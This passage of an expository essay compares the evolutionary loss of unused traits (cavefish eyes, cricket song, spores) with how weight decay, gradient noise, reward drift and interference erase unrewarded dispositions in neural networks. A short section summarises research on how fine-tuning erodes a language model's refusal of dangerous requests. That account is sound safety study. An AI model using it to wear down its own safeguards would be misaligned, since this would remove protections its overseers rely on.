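Crustaceans show how such sharing could work. They grind food in a part of the stomach called the gastric mill, and the nerve cells that drive the grinding also control swallowing. A mutation that removed one kind of grinding would probably disrupt swallowing too.

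The same argument may apply to the oceanic field crickets of Hawaii. A parasitic fly finds male crickets by their song and leaves its young on them. Several mutations have since silenced males by altering their wings, and these males have spread. All the silent types still move their wings as if singing. In the flatwing type, the effort had not fallen after at least 50 generations, even though singing uses a lot of energy. The nerve circuits that drive the movement are closely tied to other behaviours, so a mutation that stopped it might disrupt those too.

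Fifty generations is a short time, though. If 1 percent of the crickets carried a mutation that stopped the movement and gave them a 1 percent advantage, only about 1.6 percent would carry it after 50 generations. With a 10 percent advantage, about half would. The movement's persistence therefore rules out only a large disadvantage that a mutation could easily remove. Trinidadian guppies show a similar delay. After researchers moved some of them to a place with few predators, the males evolved brighter colours within about 50 generations, but the fish still swam in schools. In another population, antipredator behaviour did decline, after about twice as long.

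### Low cost, little variation and immigrants

Selection is slow to remove a trait that does the organism little harm. Some malaria parasites resist the drug chloroquine, and later mutations may have made resistance so much less harmful to the parasites that it persists after doctors stop using the drug.

Selection also needs variation. Père David's deer lived in captivity for about 800 years, apparently with few or no ticks, and still groom themselves in the pattern that removes ticks. All living members of the species descend from 18 captive animals. That bottleneck may have eliminated any variants that would have reduced grooming.

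A population can keep a useless trait if immigrants bring in working genes from places where the trait is still useful. Several pools in Chica cave hold fish that seem to be hybrids of cave and river forms. *Hybridization underlies localized trait evolution in cavefish* reports that this interbreeding may help explain why eyes, pigment and sleep vary within the cave.

In 2009, Lahti and colleagues knew of no definitive evidence that a useless trait had persisted in nature because it did little harm to fitness, lacked variation or was maintained by gene flow. Each explanation is plausible in the cases above, but so are others.

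### Traits that appear only on cue

A squirrel's response to snakes appears only when there is a snake. In a place without snakes, squirrels that would respond well and squirrels that would respond badly behave alike, so selection can't favour either. The trait also uses almost no energy while it is unused. Scheiner and Holt note that researchers have searched hard for reductions in fitness from keeping the ability to respond to the environment and have rarely found them.

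Selection cannot remove a trait while it is silent, but the trait can still decay, because mutations that damage it also escape selection. Wang and DuBose (2025) point out in *Pleiotropy and the evolutionary stability of plastic phenotypes* that traits expressed by only some individuals accumulate harmful variants through drift. Theory suggests that pleiotropy, in which one gene affects several traits, helps prevent this, because a variant that is harmless in one context may do harm in another. A silent trait whose genes have no other use should therefore last about as long as neutral decay allows.

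Losing one part of a trait can leave the rest in place but less effective. Village weavers in Africa recognise cuckoo eggs by comparing them with their own distinctive ones, and throw them out. In about the 18th century, people introduced weavers to Hispaniola, which has none of the African cuckoos that lay eggs in weavers' nests. The birds' eggs have since become less distinctive, so they can't identify foreign eggs as well, but their underlying ability to recognise and reject them is intact. On the Mexican island of Santa Catalina, a rattlesnake with only a remnant of a rattle still shakes its tail at people who approach, but makes no sound.

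Rayner and colleagues argue that behaviours generally outlast the physical traits connected with them. Their many examples support the idea, but nobody had tested it quantitatively. The examples may also be a biased sample, because people are more likely to notice a snake that shakes a missing rattle than one that has stopped.

Water fleas, which are tiny crustaceans, provide a counterexample. Some swim away from light when the water smells of fish. Researchers hatched dormant eggs from layers of lake sediment of different ages. Six of ten clones from a period with many fish showed this response, compared with none of ten from about three years earlier and one of ten from ten years later. With so few clones, chance would produce a change at least as large as the drop from six to one about 6 percent of the time. If the drop is real, it is far too fast for neutral decay, so selection probably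 acted against the response even though it appears only when the water smells of fish.

### How rarely can a trait be needed?

Some traits are useful only occasionally. If each broken copy of a gene reduces its carrier's number of young by a fraction s, but only in one generation out of every T, the average disadvantage per generation is s/T.

Mutation breaks working copies at the rate μ. Drift can spread broken copies if their average disadvantage is less than about 1/(2N). To keep the gene working, s/T must therefore exceed both μ and 1/(2N), so

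T < s/μ and T < 2Ns

If s = 0.1, μ = 10⁻⁶ and N = 1,000, the limit is 100,000 generations from mutation and 200 from drift. The shorter limit applies, so the trait has to be needed about once every 200 generations to persist. Above N = 500,000, mutation would set the shorter limit.

The drift limit isn't sharp. Kimura's formula, which gave the effect of a cost on the speed of loss, also works for an average disadvantage:

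| Trait needed once in | Average disadvantage | Rate of loss relative to neutral | Expected wait in generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 generations | 0.002 | 0.003 | 370 million |
| 100 generations | 0.001 | 0.07 | 13 million |
| 200 generations | 0.0005 | 0.31 | 3.2 million |
| 1,000 generations | 0.0001 | 0.81 | 1.2 million |
| 10,000 generations | 0.00001 | 0.98 | 1.0 million |

At T = 200, the gene lasts only about three times as long as a useless one. Halving T makes the gene last four times as long.

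In a very large population, broken copies of a gene are common even when selection maintains it. Their frequency settles near μT/s, so if the trait is needed once in 10,000 generations, about a tenth of the copies are broken at any time.

### When the average misleads

Averaging works only if the trait is needed many times while a broken copy is spreading. In a population of N = 1,000, a neutral mutation that becomes fixed takes about 4N = 4,000 generations to do so. With T = 200, the trait is needed about 20 times in that period. With T = 10,000, a broken copy can arise and replace every working copy before the trait is needed again, leaving no working copies for selection to favour.

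The trait's long-term value can't prevent this, because selection compares only individuals that are alive at the same time. Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues (2019) make this point about organisms that can adjust to different environments in *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against*. If the environment changes more slowly than generations pass, selection doesn't favour the ability to adjust, even if that ability would benefit the population in the long run. In their model the ability can still evolve, as a by-product of inefficient short-term selection.

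The average is also misleading when a trait is rarely needed but essential. In *The loss of adaptive plasticity during long periods of environmental stasis*, Masel, King and Maughan modelled a population in which only some individuals can cope with a rare environmental change. The change happens at random, on average once every 1/θ generations, and kills everyone who lacks the ability. All the survivors therefore have it, however rare it had become. The population is in danger only if the last individual with the ability disappears before the next change.

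Let τ be the expected time for that to happen in an unchanging environment. Masel and her colleagues found that the ability lasts at least 10⁸ generations on average if

τ > 18/θ

This holds when the population is large enough to produce more than one disabling mutation per generation and changes are not extremely rare.

The factor of 18 is large because random gaps vary in length. The chance that a gap lasts more than 18 times the average is e⁻¹⁸, or about one in 66 million. A smaller factor would make a fatal gap likely at some point in 10⁸ generations.

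In the two earlier examples for an unchanging environment, τ was about a million generations without a cost and 20,000 with a cost of one in 10,000. For the trait to persist, the change has to happen at least about once every 55,000 generations in the first case and every 1,100 in the second. The simple average would give a limit of a million generations in the first case, because s is 1 for a fatal change.

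The requirement is much easier to meet in a metapopulation, a group of partly separate populations that can replace one another when one dies out. There, τ has to exceed only 1.3/θ, so the average gaps in the same two examples could be about 770,000 and 15,000 generations.

This may help explain why *Bacillus subtilis* can still make spores in nature, although laboratory populations soon lose the ability. A rough estimate for that species is that a mutation breaks a sporulation gene in a given line of cells about once every 49,000 generations. If τ is about that long, a famine that kills every cell without a spore would have to happen once every 2,700 generations to preserve the ability. That many generations take about four months of uninterrupted growth, and probably much longer in soil. The calculation leaves out the disadvantage of making spores at the wrong time, which would mean famines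 had to happen more often.

### Dollo's law

Once no member of a population has a working version of a trait, selection alone can't restore it. The population needs new mutations or genes from elsewhere.

In 1893, the palaeontologist Louis Dollo argued that evolution is irreversible. He claimed, in what is now called Dollo's law, that an organism never returns exactly to an ancestor's condition, even in the ancestor's surroundings, because it keeps traces of the stages in between. Whales, for example, returned to the sea without becoming fish again. Dollo had complex structures in mind and did not deny that a simple feature could change back, so his claim was weaker than the popular version, that a lost trait never returns.

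In genetic terms, Dollo's law is a statement about probability. National Geographic's *Recoil from Dollo's Law* explains that the genes for an unneeded feature gradually turn into pseudogenes, and that repairing them all would take extraordinary luck. Carleton University's *Backpedalling on backwards evolution* adds that repeating or reversing any long series of unlikely steps is improbable. For example, morning glories that changed from blue flowers to red would have to reverse several genetic changes in the right order to make blue flowers again.

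Repair by mutation is slow even when a gene has only one fault. Suppose that a single changed base has broken a gene in every fish in a cave, and that light returns. If mutations occur at 10⁻⁸ per base per generation, and one of the three possible changes restores the original, each copy has about a 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ chance of being repaired per generation. That is more than 200 times slower than the rate at which a working *Lucifuga* vision gene breaks. A population of 32,000 fish, the estimate for Pachón, has 64,000 copies of the gene, so a repaired copy would appear about every 4,700 generations. If the repair gives an advantage of 0.005, each repaired copy has a 1 percent chance of spreading, so the expected wait for one that spreads is about 470,000 generations. If the gene has two such faults, the first repair does no good without the second. If part of the gene is missing, as in the albino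 fish with deletions in *oca2*, changing single bases can't restore it.

A silenced gene is easier to recover because its protein-coding sequence may still be intact, so one mutation that switches it back on could be enough. In *Dollo's Law and the Death and Resurrection of Genes*, Marshall, Raff and Raff (1994) used the rates at which genes lose information to estimate that genes silenced for 0.5 to 6 million years have a significant chance of being reactivated. After more than 10 million years, they thought reactivation was impossible unless selection had maintained the gene for another reason.

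The range fits the cavefish calculations, but they depend on generation time and on how many genes the trait needs. At the *Lucifuga* rate of decay, an unused gene has about a 1 percent chance of still working after 6 million years if a generation lasts one year, and a 31 percent chance if it lasts four. With one-year generations, a trait that needs ten such genes has a 2 percent chance of keeping them all working for half a million years.

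Animals can recover a trait much faster if only its expression has disappeared. Moose that grow up without predators are less watchful than others, but mothers that lose calves to returning wolves quickly become vigilant, with no change in their genes. One field cricket, *Gryllus ovisopsis*, lacks the long-range calling song of its relatives, yet researchers could make males perform the wing movements for it by giving them the right nerve-signalling chemicals. Threespine sticklebacks in lakes have largely kept their responses to predators, and these became stronger in a lake where people had introduced trout. Their lost armour was harder to replace, and its absence contributed to the extinction of one lake population after pike arrived.

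### Blind parents with sighted young

Blind cavefish can have sighted young without any genes being repaired. Richard Borowsky of New York University crossed blind fish from Molino cave with blind fish from Tinaja cave, about 100 kilometres away. According to Science News' *Seeing Again*, he turned a ring of light and dark stripes around each of the young and watched whether its eyes followed. At just over a week old, 39 percent of them followed the stripes. None of the young from a cross between Tinaja and nearby Curva cave did. According to Scientific American, the farther apart the parents' caves were, the more likely their young were to see.

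The likely explanation is that the cave populations had lost sight through different genes. If one parent has a faulty version of gene A and the other a faulty version of gene B, each young fish inherits a working copy of each gene. Neighbouring populations have more history in common, so they are more likely to share faults and have young that inherit no working copy of the affected genes.

National Geographic's *Cross breeding restores sight to blind cavefish* gives Borowsky's estimate that each lineage had changed three or four of 12 important sites in the genome. Two lineages that each changed three of the 12 at random would have at least one changed site in common 62 percent of the time. Some overlap could explain why the hybrids' eyes were smaller than normal and why the young typically went blind as they grew. The 39 percent figure suggests that fish from the same cave also differ.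 If each cave's fish had been genetically identical at these sites, all the young would have inherited the same combination, and only accidents of development could have made some see and others not.

Crossing fish from different caves doesn't restore every river-fish trait. Choy and colleagues found that hybrids between caves slept less than river fish and kept the extra vibration-sensing organs of cavefish. Pachón–Molino hybrids were albino, since both parents carry faults in the same pigment gene. *Development of the Astyanax mexicanus circadian clock and non-visual light responses* reports that hybrids of Pachón and Chica fish, like Pachón embryos, failed to switch on the clock genes that normally respond to light when exposed to it for three hours, starting five hours after fertilisation. In these cases, either fish from both caves carry changes in the same genes, or the cave version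 of a gene has its effect even when a river version is present.

### The eyed fish of Caballo Moro

Blind fish in Caballo Moro, a cave in north-eastern Mexico, once seemed to have evolved eyes again. Part of the cave's roof collapsed thousands of years ago, and light now reaches one half of a pool about 90 metres long. Espinasa and Borowsky collected 41 fish there for *Eyed Cave Fish in a Karst Window* (2000). Twenty-one had eyes and pigment, 18 had neither, and two were intermediate. Ten of 17 fish caught on the light side had eyes, compared with one of eight on the dark side. In the light, the eyed fish chased and nipped the blind ones.

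Espinasa and Borowsky compared the cave's eyed and blind fish with river fish using DNA fingerprints, patterns of DNA fragments that differ between populations. On a scale based on how many fragments differ, the eyed and blind fish were 0.101 apart, while the eyed fish were 0.337 from river fish and the blind fish 0.359. This ruled out the possibility that the eyed fish had recently come from the river.

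The remaining explanations were that river fish had entered long ago and interbred with the blind fish, or that blind fish had evolved eyes again once light returned. Espinasa and Borowsky reasoned that interbreeding should have left the eyed fish closer to river fish than the blind ones were. They judged the two distances about equal and tentatively accepted that the eyes had evolved again. But the eyed fish were slightly closer to river fish, and slightly farther from other cavefish, than the blind fish were (0.253 against 0.240 for the distance to other cavefish). Both differences are in the direction expected from interbreeding, but they are too small to settle the matter.

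*Long-term hybridization in a karst window reveals the genetic basis* (Kellermeyer, Seidel and colleagues, 2024), which Espinasa co-wrote, later compared whole genomes from the eyed and blind fish, and the results pointed to interbreeding. According to Mexico News Daily's *Sighted and blind fish share the same cave in Tamaulipas*, the eyed fish descend from river fish that entered the cave about 3,300 to 4,300 generations ago and bred with the blind fish already there. Their working eye genes came from the river fish, so the eyes had not evolved again.

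The rest of the eyed fish's genome comes mostly from the cave. Nicolas Rohner, one of the researchers, told Discover Wildlife (*When a mountain collapsed in Mexico, light fell upon an underground lake*) that the eyed fish resemble river fish at first glance but are closer to cavefish in physiology and behaviour. Selection in the light probably preserved the river versions of the eye genes while interbreeding replaced much of the other DNA.

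OMIA's *Anophthalmia/microphthalmia, GJA8-related in Astyanax mexicanus (Mexican tetra)*, an entry in a database of inherited animal traits, reports that the study linked seven regions of the genome to eyelessness. If the two forms bred freely with each other, many of their young should have a mix of river and cave versions of these regions and intermediate-sized eyes. Only two of the 41 fish were intermediate, so either the forms must mostly breed with their own kind, or fish with intermediate eyes must do badly in both halves of the pool.

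## What can erase an unrewarded disposition during gradient descent?

Weights do not mutate as unused genes do, so anything that erases an unrewarded disposition has to come from the training rule itself.

Many developers use a refinement of gradient descent called AdamW, the default in many software frameworks according to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026). In simplified form, each step does this to every weight:

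new weight = old weight − η × (scaled slope) − ηλ × (old weight)

As in plain gradient descent, η is the learning rate. The software measures each slope on a minibatch, a small random sample of the training examples. To get the scaled slope, it averages the slopes from recent steps and divides by their typical size. The last term is weight decay, and the small number λ sets its strength.

### When the slope is zero

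The model that learned to answer French questions in French before its fine-tuning on English programming tasks may have a few weights that matter only for French questions. Their gradients would be exactly zero on all the new examples, so without weight decay they would keep their values however long the training lasted.

Some weights in language models never affect the training loss. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. If a token never occurs in the training text, its embedding never enters the calculation. Land and Bartolo (2024) point out in *Fishing for Magikarp* that only weight decay can then change the embedding. Without decay, it stays at its starting value.

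Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, checked this in OLMoE-1B-7B, a language model with public training text. They found 251 embeddings that had shrunk almost to nothing. None of their tokens appeared in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training text, and every token that did appear had an embedding of normal size. The 251 embeddings had held only random starting numbers, not a disposition, but the rule applies in the same way to any weight with zero slope.

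Elsewhere in a network, slopes of exactly zero are probably rare, because most weights help to process nearly all text. A weight that the French habit depends on will usually have a small effect on English programming too. Under AdamW, a weight with tiny slopes can move as far as one with large slopes, because optimisers of this family move a weight by about η per step whatever the size of its slope, as Wilam (2026) notes in *Representational drift in a code model*.

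### Weight decay

When the slope is zero, each step multiplies the weight by (1 − ηλ). After t steps, the share that remains is

(1 − ηλ)^t ≈ e^(−ηλt)

This is the same curve as for a useless gene's chance of still working, with ηλ in place of the mutation rate μ, although the weight shrinks gradually and a gene breaks all at once. The weight's half-life is ln 2/(ηλ), or about 690,000 steps when η = 10⁻⁴ and λ = 0.01. At that rate, 10,000 steps remove only about 1 percent of the weight.

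*Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* gives 0.01 as a common value of λ, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as typical for training language models. The higher value cuts the half-life to 69,000 steps. Only the product ηλ matters, as *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) notes, so a learning rate ten times lower would cancel the difference. The table compares the example with three runs that Liu and colleagues describe. For the two runs in which the learning rate varied, it gives the peak rate.

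| Run | η | λ | Steps | Share of an unused weight left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning example | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 99% |
| Adapting a released model to a new language | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 99.9% |
| Test on small networks | 0.003 | 0.1 | 3,000 | 41% |
| Original training of OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.0004 | 0.1 | 1.22 million | 0.0000000003% |

In the small-network test, Liu and colleagues included 500 tokens that never appeared in the training data. The shrinkage of their embeddings matched the formula's prediction to five significant digits. Without weight decay, the embeddings kept their size.

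A behaviour usually fades more slowly than the weights that produce it. Suppose those weights give a French reply a score 4 points above an English one, which makes French 98.2 percent likely under the usual conversion of scores to probabilities. Shrinking the gap by 1 percent lowers that to 98.1 percent, and halving it still leaves 88 percent. If the behaviour depends on several layers of unused weights, the shrinkage compounds across them. But most language models rescale signals between layers, which can keep uniform shrinkage from affecting the behaviour for a long time.

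Weights that the training data still use do not fade away, because the loss rises as they shrink and the slope pushes them back. In plain gradient descent the balance is easy to work out. Let w* be the best value of a weight, and let h say how sharply the loss rises on either side, so that the slope at w is h(w − w*). Decay and slope cancel when

w = w* × h / (h + λ)

With λ = 0.01, a weight with h = 1 settles at 99 percent of its best value, one with h = 0.01 settles at half, and one with h = 0 shrinks to zero. AdamW's scaling changes these numbers, but the slope of the loss still opposes decay. Purifying selection opposes mutation in a similar way. Mutation acts on every gene all the time, as decay acts on every weight, and selection preserves only the genes in use.

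Occasional use can be enough to preserve a token's embedding. A token that appeared once in the sample of 364 million tokens probably appeared around 14,000 times in OLMoE's full training text of 5.13 trillion tokens, or about once every 90 steps. Its embedding would shrink by less than half a percent between uses, and the next use could easily reverse that. The data don't show how much rarer a token could be before its embedding began to disappear.

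A second use also protects a weight. Some models use a single table of embeddings both to read tokens and to predict them. Training on each prediction lowers the probability of every token that did not come next, so even the embedding of a token that never occurs gets a gradient at each step. Liu and colleagues found near-zero embeddings for usable tokens in 67 of 190 models with separate tables, but in none of the 101 with a shared table. The second use preserves an embedding's size but may not preserve its content. Land and Bartolo expect the prediction embeddings of untrained tokens to end up pointing in much the same direction, because training pushes them all the same way.

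Decay can also make a loss harder to reverse. Some newer language models pass information along the text through gates instead of relying only on attention. In these models, a token with a near-zero embedding inflates gradients by more than 30 orders of magnitude. The numbers overflow, and the software discards the whole update for that step. This happened on about 20 percent of steps when Liu and colleagues trained one such model on Telugu text. The shrunken embeddings stayed frozen, so they could not recover.

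### What decay charges for

Weight decay imposes a constitutive cost, one that applies whether or not the disposition ever shows. The penalty depends on the size of the weights, not on energy use. A cavefish eye uses oxygen and a bacterial spore takes ATP to make, whereas a network does the same multiplications whether a weight is 0.5 or 0.0001, and the loss does not normally count computation. A disposition that needs long, complex processing is therefore penalized no more than a simple one with weights of the same size.

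Weight decay favours spreading a behaviour across many small weights. Suppose a network has to add 1 to some score, and all the relevant inputs equal 1. One weight of 1 would do it, and so would 100 weights of 0.01. At least in plain gradient descent, weight decay acts like a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which is 1 in the first arrangement and 0.01 in the second. The nearest biological equivalent is the burden of copying DNA, which depends on a gene's length and not on what the gene does.

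Older software often applied the penalty by adding the squared weights to the loss instead, so the penalty's slope went through the optimiser's scaling. *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) showed that this is not equivalent to weight decay under such optimisers, and separated the two to create AdamW. Under the older method, if a weight has no other slope, the optimiser divides the penalty's slope, which is λ times the weight, by that slope's typical size. This leaves 1, so the weight moves a full η towards zero at every step, whatever λ is. At η = 10⁻⁴, a weight of 0.05 would reach zero in about 500 steps. Random slopes much larger than the penalty's would slow this down greatly, so only weights with almost no other slope would vanish that fast.

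### Noise that favours flat regions

Because each minibatch is a random sample, the gradient varies from step to step even after the network has learned its task. This variation resembles genetic drift but works differently.

Suppose a network has two weights, a and b, and is trained to make its output, a × b, equal 1. The pairs (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (10, 0.1) all do this perfectly, and they lie on a curve of perfect solutions. Moving along the curve is a flat direction, meaning that it leaves the loss unchanged. The loss is flatter around some of these solutions than around others. An error of 0.01 in b changes the output by 0.01 at (1, 1) but by 0.1 at (10, 0.1).

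Let r be the output minus the target. With the usual squared-error loss, plain gradient descent lowers a by ηrb and b by ηra. Multiplying out gives

new (a² − b²) = (1 − η²r²) × old (a² − b²)

Whether the output was too high or too low, the difference between a² and b² shrinks, which moves the weights towards (1, 1), the flattest point on the curve. If every example has the target 1, r soon reaches zero and the movement stops. If the targets vary at random around 1 (label noise), r keeps varying and the movement continues. The movement is slow because its speed depends on η². With errors of typical size 1 and η = 10⁻⁴, the difference has a half-life of about 69 million steps, a hundred times the weight-decay half-life of 690,000 steps.

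The same bias exists in much larger networks. *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process* (Blanc et al., 2019) describes it for networks that already fit their training data. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (Damian, Ma and Lee, 2021) proves that label noise acts like an extra penalty on sharply curved regions of the loss, and that the penalty grows as the learning rate η rises or the minibatch shrinks. Minibatch sampling alone has no such effect once the network fits every example perfectly, because every example's gradient is then zero. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) extends the analysis to other kinds of noise and to about 1/η² steps, the time the weights need to move a substantial distance along the flat directions. At η = 10⁻⁴, that is 100 million steps.

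Language models probably resemble the noisy-label case, since the same words can precede many different continuations and no model can fit them all. But the noise doesn't change weights that matter only for French, because their slope is zero on every English example. It acts on the weights that French shares with English programming. With many different settings of those weights, the model may write code equally well but answer French questions differently, and the drift towards flat regions doesn't depend on those answers.

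Noise can also remove parts of a network. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) describes how noise draws networks towards simpler ones in which some neurons, the units inside each layer, vanish or duplicate others. Stronger noise increases this attraction. If all of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are zero, the slopes on them are also zero in common designs, so the weights stay at zero, much as a gene variant stays lost once its last copy has gone. But noise cannot remove a neuron that only an unrewarded disposition needs if the slopes on its weights are zero on all the new examples, because noise cannot then move those weights.

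### Neurons change while behaviour stays the same

Representational drift is a lasting change in a network's internal representations that leaves its performance unchanged, which is how *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025) distinguishes it from forgetting. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) shows mathematically that minibatch noise makes a small network's weights wander among equally good solutions, and that representations of frequently seen inputs drift more slowly. *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations* (Pashakhanloo, 2025) shows that inputs a network has learned to ignore add to the drift in its representations of the inputs it uses. In several simple networks, the drift rate grew as the cube of the learning rate, so halving the learning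 rate cut it eightfold.

Wilam looked for the same thing in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for programming, during its original training. He followed 169 elements of the Python language, such as the word that starts a loop, and identified the 5 percent of neurons that responded most to each. For the 16 elements whose grammar dictates what comes next, the model's predictions had mostly stopped improving after 84 billion of the 2 trillion training tokens. Yet by the end of training, only 14 percent of the neurons identified at that point were still in the set, and removing the old set did no clearly greater harm than removing a random one. Contrary to the earlier theory, the sets for elements that appear more often in code did not drift more slowly.

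All these elements were still in the training data, so each time the neurons changed, training could adjust the later layers to match. But if the shared neurons that an unrewarded disposition relies on take on other roles, nothing updates the weights that read them to preserve the disposition. This is an inference from Wilam's results that he did not test. It suggests that a behaviour may depend on continued training long after its performance has stopped improving.

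### Drift between equally rewarded replies

So far, the new data has contained no French questions. If they do appear during reinforcement learning, and French and English replies earn the same reward, individual training steps still change the scores, but the average change is zero.

The simplest version is Cross's learning rule, which *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) calls arguably the origin of reinforcement learning. It adjusts the probability p of a French reply directly. After a French reply with reward u, between 0 and 1, p rises by αu(1 − p). After an English reply with reward u, p falls by αup. Here α is the learning rate. If both replies always earn 1, the average change in p is

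p × α(1 − p) − (1 − p) × αp = 0

and the variance of the change is

p × α²(1 − p)² + (1 − p) × α²p² = α²p(1 − p)

This variance equals that of genetic drift in the Wright-Fisher model, p(1 − p)/(2N), if 2N = 1/α². A learner with α = 0.01 therefore drifts like a population of 5,000 fish. The average of p(1 − p) halves about every 6,900 replies, and the model eventually answers almost always in one language. The chance that this language is French equals the starting value of p, just as a neutral mutation's chance of fixing equals its starting frequency.

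When one reply gets more reward than the other, the rule behaves like selection. If French gets d more reward, the average change in p is αd × p(1 − p), so αd takes the place of the selection coefficient. Drift outweighs selection when αd is well below α², which means d is well below α. Starting from p = 0.5, the approximation that underlies Kimura's formula gives the reply with the higher reward a 73 percent chance of taking over when d equals α and a 99 percent chance when d is five times α.

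According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), Börgers and Sarin proved in 1997 that with very small steps Cross's rule becomes the replicator equation, the standard formula for how selection changes the frequencies of competing types. *From Pheromones to Policies* (2025) describes the converse, in which a population whose members copy successful neighbours behaves collectively like a single Cross learner.

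Common training methods remove much of this drift by subtracting a baseline, usually an estimate of the average reward, from each reward before updating the model. If every reply earns 1 and the baseline is 1, the difference is zero and p never moves. The drift returns when rewards vary for reasons unrelated to the reply's language. Suppose the code works 80 percent of the time in either language and the baseline is 0.8. A French reply whose code works raises p, and one whose code fails lowers it. The variance per step is 0.16 × α²p(1 − p), about a sixth of what it is when every reply earns 1 and there is no baseline.

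Networks also adjust scores rather than probabilities, which slows the drift of strong habits. With one score per reply, the variance is a quarter of what Cross's rule gives at p = 0.5, and about 1/2,500 of it at p = 0.99. So equal rewards could easily tip a model undecided between two languages, but would take very long to undo a firm habit.

### Interference

The most direct threat to an unrewarded disposition is training on something else. Let the old loss measure how badly the model performs the old behaviour. Developers don't compute it during the new training, but each step changes it anyway. For plain gradient descent and a small step, the change is

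change in old loss ≈ −η × (old gradient · new gradient)

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies each weight's slope on the old loss by its slope on the new loss and adds up the results. Suppose a model has two weights, with old slopes of 2 and −1 and new slopes of 1 and 3. The dot product is 2 × 1 + (−1) × 3 = −1, so with η = 0.01 the old loss rises by 0.01. The change to the first weight lowers the old loss by 0.02, but the change to the second raises it by 0.03.

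A positive dot product between the old and new gradients means that the new training also improves the old behaviour. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) calls this transfer, and uses interference for gradients that point in opposite directions. *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026) varied a second task from an exact copy of the first to its exact opposite, and found that forgetting grew as the gradients went from aligned to opposed.

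Interference closely resembles antagonistic pleiotropy, because a training step follows only the new loss. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) taught five language models new answers and compared each weight's gradient on those answers with its gradient on questions the models already answered correctly. The two gradients had opposite signs for between 47 and 76 percent of the weights. Their dot product was negative in every case, even where the conflicting weights were a minority, because those weights' products were larger in magnitude. Forgetting was concentrated among the questions with the most negative dot products.

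However, the dot product is zero if training has taken the old behaviour to its best possible setting, because the old loss is then at a minimum and all its slopes are zero. Any change in the old loss then comes from its curvature. Near a minimum, moving a weight by δ raises the loss by about ½hδ², where h is again how sharply the loss rises. With h = 1, a movement of 0.01 raises it by 0.00005, and a movement of 0.1 raises it by 0.005. Small changes therefore do little harm to a well-learned disposition, but any change to a weight it depends on does some harm, whichever direction the weight moves.

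Fine-tuning can damage a behaviour that is sensitive to only a few combinations of a large model's billions of weights. A random step would hardly touch those combinations, but fine-tuning steps aren't random. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) explains how this affects a model's habit of refusing dangerous requests. (Max Springer, the lead author, is not the Springer of the mole study.) If the steps have a component along a sensitive combination, movement in that direction grows in proportion to training time, and the damage grows with the square of training time. Even if they start with no such component, the curvature of the new task's loss can bend the path towards a sensitive combination. The damage then grows with the fourth power of time, so doubling the training multiplies it by about 16.

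This matters for a common remedy that removes from each step the part lying along the old behaviour's gradients. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) shows that this leaves only an effect of order η² on the old loss at each step. Springer and colleagues argue that the sensitive directions change as the weights move, so protection calculated only at the start will eventually fail. Their proof covers early training and assumes that the curvature bends the path. They found that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, but measuring the bending would have taken too much computation, so the fourth-power law remains a prediction.

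### Short fine-tuning and long training

In a short run, interference should cause nearly all the damage. Over 10,000 steps with a learning rate of η = 10⁻⁴, weight decay with λ = 0.01 removes about 0.0005 from a weight of 0.05. If AdamW's steps of about η were independent and random in direction, they would move the weight about η × √10,000 = 0.01, or twenty times as far. In the one layer of OpenCoder that Wilam measured, the weights moved 0.3 to 0.67 times as far as this estimate because successive steps partly cancelled. Steps all in the same direction could move the weight by as much as 1, but gradients usually shrink or change sign well before that as the network learns the new task.

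Over a million steps at the same learning rate, decay removes 63 percent of an unused weight when λ = 0.01 and practically all of it when λ = 0.1. At the rate in the two-weight example, the bias towards flat regions would reduce the imbalance by only 1 percent over the same number of steps. Weight decay is therefore the most likely cause of complete erasure in long training, but only for weights that training on the new data does not otherwise change.

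How a network stores a disposition matters as much as how long training lasts. If the disposition shares weights with rewarded behaviour, gradients from that behaviour keep the weights from shrinking but may also change them in ways that damage the disposition, even in a short training run. If it has its own weights, the new training can't overwrite them, but weight decay shrinks them at the rate ηλ, the learning rate times the decay coefficient. Real dispositions probably use both kinds of weight, so part of one could disappear early while the rest remained nearly intact.

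## What happens in experiments when a trained behaviour is no longer rewarded?

A model's answers alone may not show how much of a disposition it has lost if one part can disappear while another stays intact. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, therefore tracked both the output of small language models and how the models processed the same material internally.

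### A grammar with half its rules removed

Most of their experiments used an artificial grammar that they had generated, so they knew its rules exactly. The grammar starts with one of 24 symbols and, in each of four rounds, replaces every symbol with a pair, which gives a sequence of 16. In every round, each symbol has six possible pairs, and no two symbols share a pair, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from the sequence to the first symbol.

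Luo and colleagues trained a network with 12.6 million weights for a million steps to predict the next symbol in a sequence. They then deleted three of the six pairs for every symbol and trained the network for up to 10 million more steps on sequences built from the remaining pairs.

Before this fine-tuning, about half the pairs in the sequences the network generated were ones the researchers would delete. That share soon fell almost to zero. Pairs from the last round of the grammar disappeared first, and pairs from each earlier round took about 1.7 times as long to disappear as those from the round after it.

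The network could still read the deleted pairs, though. When they appeared earlier in a sequence, it predicted the end almost as well as possible. Its internal representation of a symbol also stayed nearly the same whether the symbol appeared as a kept pair or a deleted one. Both measures got worse only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning steps.

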